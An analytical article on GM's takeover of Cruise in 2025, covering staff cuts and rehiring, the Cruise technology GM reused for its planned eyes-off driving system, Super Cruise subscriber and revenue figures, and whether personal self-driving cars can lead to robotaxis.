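On February 4, 2025, GM bought the last few percent of Cruise's shares, and Cruise dismissed about half of its staff. Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, explained in an email that the company was moving from ride-hailing to self-driving cars for private buyers, so "our staffing and resource needs have dramatically changed," according to a CNBC report quoted in SiliconANGLE's *GM lays off half of Cruise employees* (2025). The week before, GM had offered jobs to the people it wanted to keep. Most were developers, according to heise's *Robotaxi company Cruise*.

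Reports of the number of jobs cut differ slightly. Transport Topics reported about 1,000 cuts, almost half the workforce, which implies a staff of around 2,100. Cruise employed 2,300 people in December, and half of that would be 1,150. Some staff had probably left before the cuts, since they had known for eight weeks that the robotaxi business was closing.

Marc Whitten, the chief executive, left after seven months. Steve Kenner, the chief safety officer, Rob Grant, the head of public policy, and Nilka Thomas, the head of human resources, also left. Glidden stayed temporarily to help with the transition, and Mo Elshenawy, the chief technology officer, agreed to stay until the end of April. Cruise promised the others severance packages and career support but gave no terms, according to *Cruise Jobs Lost as General Motors Takes Complete Control* (Hope, 2025).

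Six months later, on August 6, GM's new head of product, Sterling Anderson, told employees that the company was seeking to rehire some former Cruise staff to work on self-driving cars for private owners, CBT News reported. Anderson had run Tesla's Autopilot programme and later worked at Aurora, a self-driving truck company. It is unclear how many former Cruise staff returned.

The rehiring suggests that GM had dismissed, or failed to keep, engineers it needed. Some of the layoffs still made sense, because GM had no further use for people who ran a taxi service. The Road to Autonomy, an industry newsletter, described a familiar pattern of "buying, starting, stopping, and restarting" and raised the possibility that this was another false start.

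### What GM kept

On October 22, 2025, GM announced that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028. It said it was using Cruise's perception software, AI models and simulation tools to develop the new system (GM, 2025).

Perception software combines readings from a car's sensors into a single picture of its surroundings, which private cars need as much as robotaxis do. GM's eyes-off car will use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The first Super Cruise used only cameras and radar on the road, so Cruise's engineers probably brought GM useful experience with lidar.

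The simulation tools should transfer well because they are useful for any kind of self-driving car. Engineers can replay an event from the road, change it and see how the software responds, which lets them test a rare hazard repeatedly without endangering anyone. In *Building the driver of the future*, Haq (2026), who leads GM's work on vehicle autonomy, writes that GM now simulates about 100 years of human driving every day. Haq also concedes that simulation cannot fully reproduce real driving, and says road tests can add details such as unusual construction layouts and worn lane markings.

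The value of Cruise's driving data is harder to judge. Cruise logged 5 million driverless miles, mostly on city streets, far fewer than the 800 million miles Super Cruise had logged by March 2026. But Cruise's data shows what its software did by itself, including its mistakes.

Cruise also collected its data with its own sensors. GM has since sent out hundreds of vehicles with the sensors and computers it intends to sell, and by March they had driven more than a million miles in 34 states. GM (2026) says this newer dataset powers the system it is testing. GM would have needed it less if Cruise's recordings had been a good substitute. Haq argues that modern AI models need less retraining when the vehicle or sensors change, which would make the old data more useful.

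In a September 2026 Fortune interview, *GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars*, Barra defended the purchase of Cruise. "A lot transferred," she said, and she would probably make the same decision again given what GM knew at the time. But she also said that "we were a generation behind on technology" and that catching up would have taken a lot of time and money.

GM had not been this blunt when it left the robotaxi business. The admission also weakens Barra's defence, because software that was a generation behind in robotaxis is probably outdated in Cadillacs too. Cruise's engineers and simulation tools are probably worth more to GM than its original driving software. InsideEVs' *GM’s Next-Gen Super Cruise Is Training On ‘100 Years Of Human Driving’* reports that Barra has also said AI generates nearly 90% of the code from GM's autonomy team, so the share that dates from Cruise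 is probably shrinking.

### What does not carry over easily

Fares collected for much of the day can cover the cost of a robotaxi's expensive sensors, but a private car is parked most of the time and its buyer has to pay for the equipment. GM is starting with the Escalade IQ, an expensive car on which the extra cost is less noticeable. Haq expects GM to bring costs down by sharing some sensors, computers and software between its hands-free and eyes-off cars.

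Cruise worked only in cities it had mapped. Super Cruise also depends on maps and covers more than 750,000 miles of road in the US and Canada, according to *How General Motors Is Turning Software And Subscriptions Into A Money Machine* (George, 2026). GM therefore has plenty of experience with highway maps. But city streets have more junctions, crossings and parked cars per mile than highways, and owners will expect a car to work in more than a few cities.

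Cruise also had remote staff who helped cars that got stuck. An eyes-off car can do without them because the person in the driver's seat can take over. Haq says GM eventually wants vehicles to "operate on their owner's behalf in certain environments." If GM sold cars that could travel empty, it would need remote staff again, or something like them, because nobody would be aboard to help when a car got stuck.

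### The eyes-off plan

GM plans to introduce eyes-off driving on highways first and then extend it to "driveway-to-driveway" trips. Turquoise lights on the dashboard and mirrors will show when the system is active. Kelley Blue Book's *GM Begins Testing Eyes-Off Driving* classes the system as Level 3.

In March 2026, GM began testing the system on limited-access highways in California and Michigan, with a trained driver at the wheel of every car. It said more than 200 vehicles would soon be on the road. That figure includes cars that people drive manually, although some news reports described all of the vehicles as testing the new system.

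GM is also testing drivers at its technical centre in Warren, Michigan, where hundreds of volunteers have sat in real cars inside a simulator while researchers tracked their eyes, heart rate and stress, St. John and Householder reported. The researchers get some volunteers absorbed in the phone game Candy Crush, then interrupt them and measure how many seconds they need to regain full control. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 1,000 feet in ten seconds, so the software has to recognise many problems long before the car reaches them.

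On October 21, 2026, GM said it would extend eyes-off driving to big pickup trucks and SUVs, its best-selling and most profitable vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets ‘Eyes-Off’ Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). It named no models and gave no date. EconoTimes (2026) reported that GM had begun testing pre-production vehicles on a track. By then the target for the Escalade IQ was "as early as 2028," depending on development and validation. A year earlier, GM had said 2028 without qualification.

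GM often cites Super Cruise's safety record of more than 700 million hands-free miles by October 2025 without a reported crash attributed to the system. That is a good record for driver assistance, but drivers were supposed to be watching the road for all of those miles, so it is little evidence of how safely the car would drive if they weren't.

The market for eyes-off driving is also unproven. Mercedes-Benz and a few others have offered it, usually in small areas and at low speeds, such as stop-and-go traffic. St. John and Householder found no passenger vehicle with the technology in production in October 2026, and noted that carmakers had discontinued their earlier, limited versions. Some industry executives doubt that enough buyers want it and worry about who is liable when control passes from the car back to its driver, according to Claims Journal. GM needs approval state by state, so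 even a system ready in 2028 may not be legal everywhere.

### Super Cruise's users and revenue

Barra told analysts in January 2025 that Super Cruise would bring in about $2 billion a year within five years. It then had roughly 360,000 customers, but GM had little evidence of what they would pay for. Only about 18,000 vehicles had reached the end of their three-year trial, and about 20% of those owners, or around 3,600 people, had subscribed, according to the transcript in Bakst.

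Super Cruise had more than 620,000 subscribers at the end of 2025, up 80% in a year, and GM took in $234 million in revenue from them, George reported. GM expects about $400 million in 2026 and said in October that it was on track. Wheelfront said in the spring that GM was on pace for 850,000 users by the end of the year, while Tesla already had 1.28 million subscribers to its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving.

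These subscriber numbers are less impressive than they look because GM includes three years of Super Cruise with a new car and counts those buyers as subscribers. By GM's figures, only about 51,000 vehicles were due to have finished their trials by the end of 2025, so more than nine in ten subscribers had probably not yet had to decide whether to renew. The available renewal figures are mixed. Jacobson, GM's finance chief, said in January 2026 that a little over 40% of people who bought used cars with Super Cruise kept paying for it.

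A better test will come in 2028, when the prepaid period ends for most of the roughly 275,000 subscribers GM added in 2025.

Super Cruise's revenue would have to grow by about 71% a year for three years after 2026 to reach $2 billion in 2029. GM expects the same rate for 2026, so the target is possible, but growth usually slows as a business gets bigger. To help reach it, GM is making Super Cruise standard on expensive versions of its new Silverado and Sierra pickups. Barra expects GM's changes to those trucks to add 160,000 Super Cruise vehicles, according to Benzinga's *General Motors Reports Q2 2026 Results* (2026).

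The price is a bigger obstacle. Super Cruise costs about $400 a year after the trial, so $2 billion would take five million subscribers. GM will probably need to sell something more expensive, and eyes-off driving is the obvious candidate. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told St. John and Householder that customers will be more willing to pay once they get some of their time back. GM has not forecast revenue from eyes-off driving.

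Cruise has probably contributed little to Super Cruise's growth so far, because GM was already selling the system on many models when it absorbed Cruise's engineers. If Cruise's technology earns GM significant money, it will most likely be through the eyes-off system.

### Whether personal cars lead to full self-driving

Anderson thinks GM's approach could still lead to robotaxis. "Ultimately, the two converge," he told Business Insider in June 2026, in an interview reposted by SelfDrivingCars360. GM would start with long highway drives, where automation is most useful to car owners, then add main roads and city centres. Eventually its cars would be able to drive everywhere a robotaxi can. In *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*, Popa (2026) took this to mean that a ride-hailing business remains possible.

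This plan is attractive because car buyers pay for each step and GM learns from their driving. Haq contrasts GM's huge customer fleet with a small driverless fleet that might cover a few million miles a year. That fairly described Cruise, but Waymo has now driven roughly 200 million miles without a human driver.

Anderson's argument is about where the cars can drive, but a robotaxi also has to drive with nobody ready to take over. Even if GM offered Level 3 on every street in America, it would not have a robotaxi, because Level 3 software can pass a difficult situation to the driver. Level 4 software has to deal with the situation or stop safely by itself.

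Cities also make it harder to hand control back to the driver. On a highway, a car may be able to give its driver several seconds' warning of a closed lane. If a child runs out between parked cars, there is no time to warn someone who is watching a film. GM may therefore be unable to extend Level 3 gradually from highways into city centres, and its software may have to be close to Level 4 before drivers there can safely look away.

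Highways may not be an easy place to start. Waymo's cars have far more driverless experience than GM's, but they are off freeways because they kept entering closed construction zones. A person in the driver's seat would help only if the software recognised the closure in time to alert the driver, or if the driver happened to look up.

Tesla is the best evidence for Anderson's view. It sold driver assistance to private owners for years and now runs robotaxis without a human driver in Texas and Florida. CBT News reported that it also seems to plan to let owners enrol their own cars in its robotaxi network. But owners who use Full Self-Driving must still watch the road, even after nearly 10 billion miles of use. Tesla first removed the driver in a fleet it controls, in cities it chose, while GM hopes to do so first in cars it sells to the public.

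Barra emphasizes the differences between the two businesses more than Anderson does. She told Fortune there are "significant differences between robotaxis and personal autonomy," and that GM does not run bus or taxi fleets. Even if Anderson is right about the technology, GM would still need to run a fleet or find a partner to run one, and its reluctance to do so itself was one reason it closed Cruise.

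GM will probably face competition in eyes-off driving. Abuelsamid says "a whole group of companies" is aiming to launch systems for highway speeds in 2028. Barra still gives no date for a GM car that can drive itself everywhere. "I'm done making predictions," she told Fortune, because she had originally predicted that GM would be on the road in 2019.
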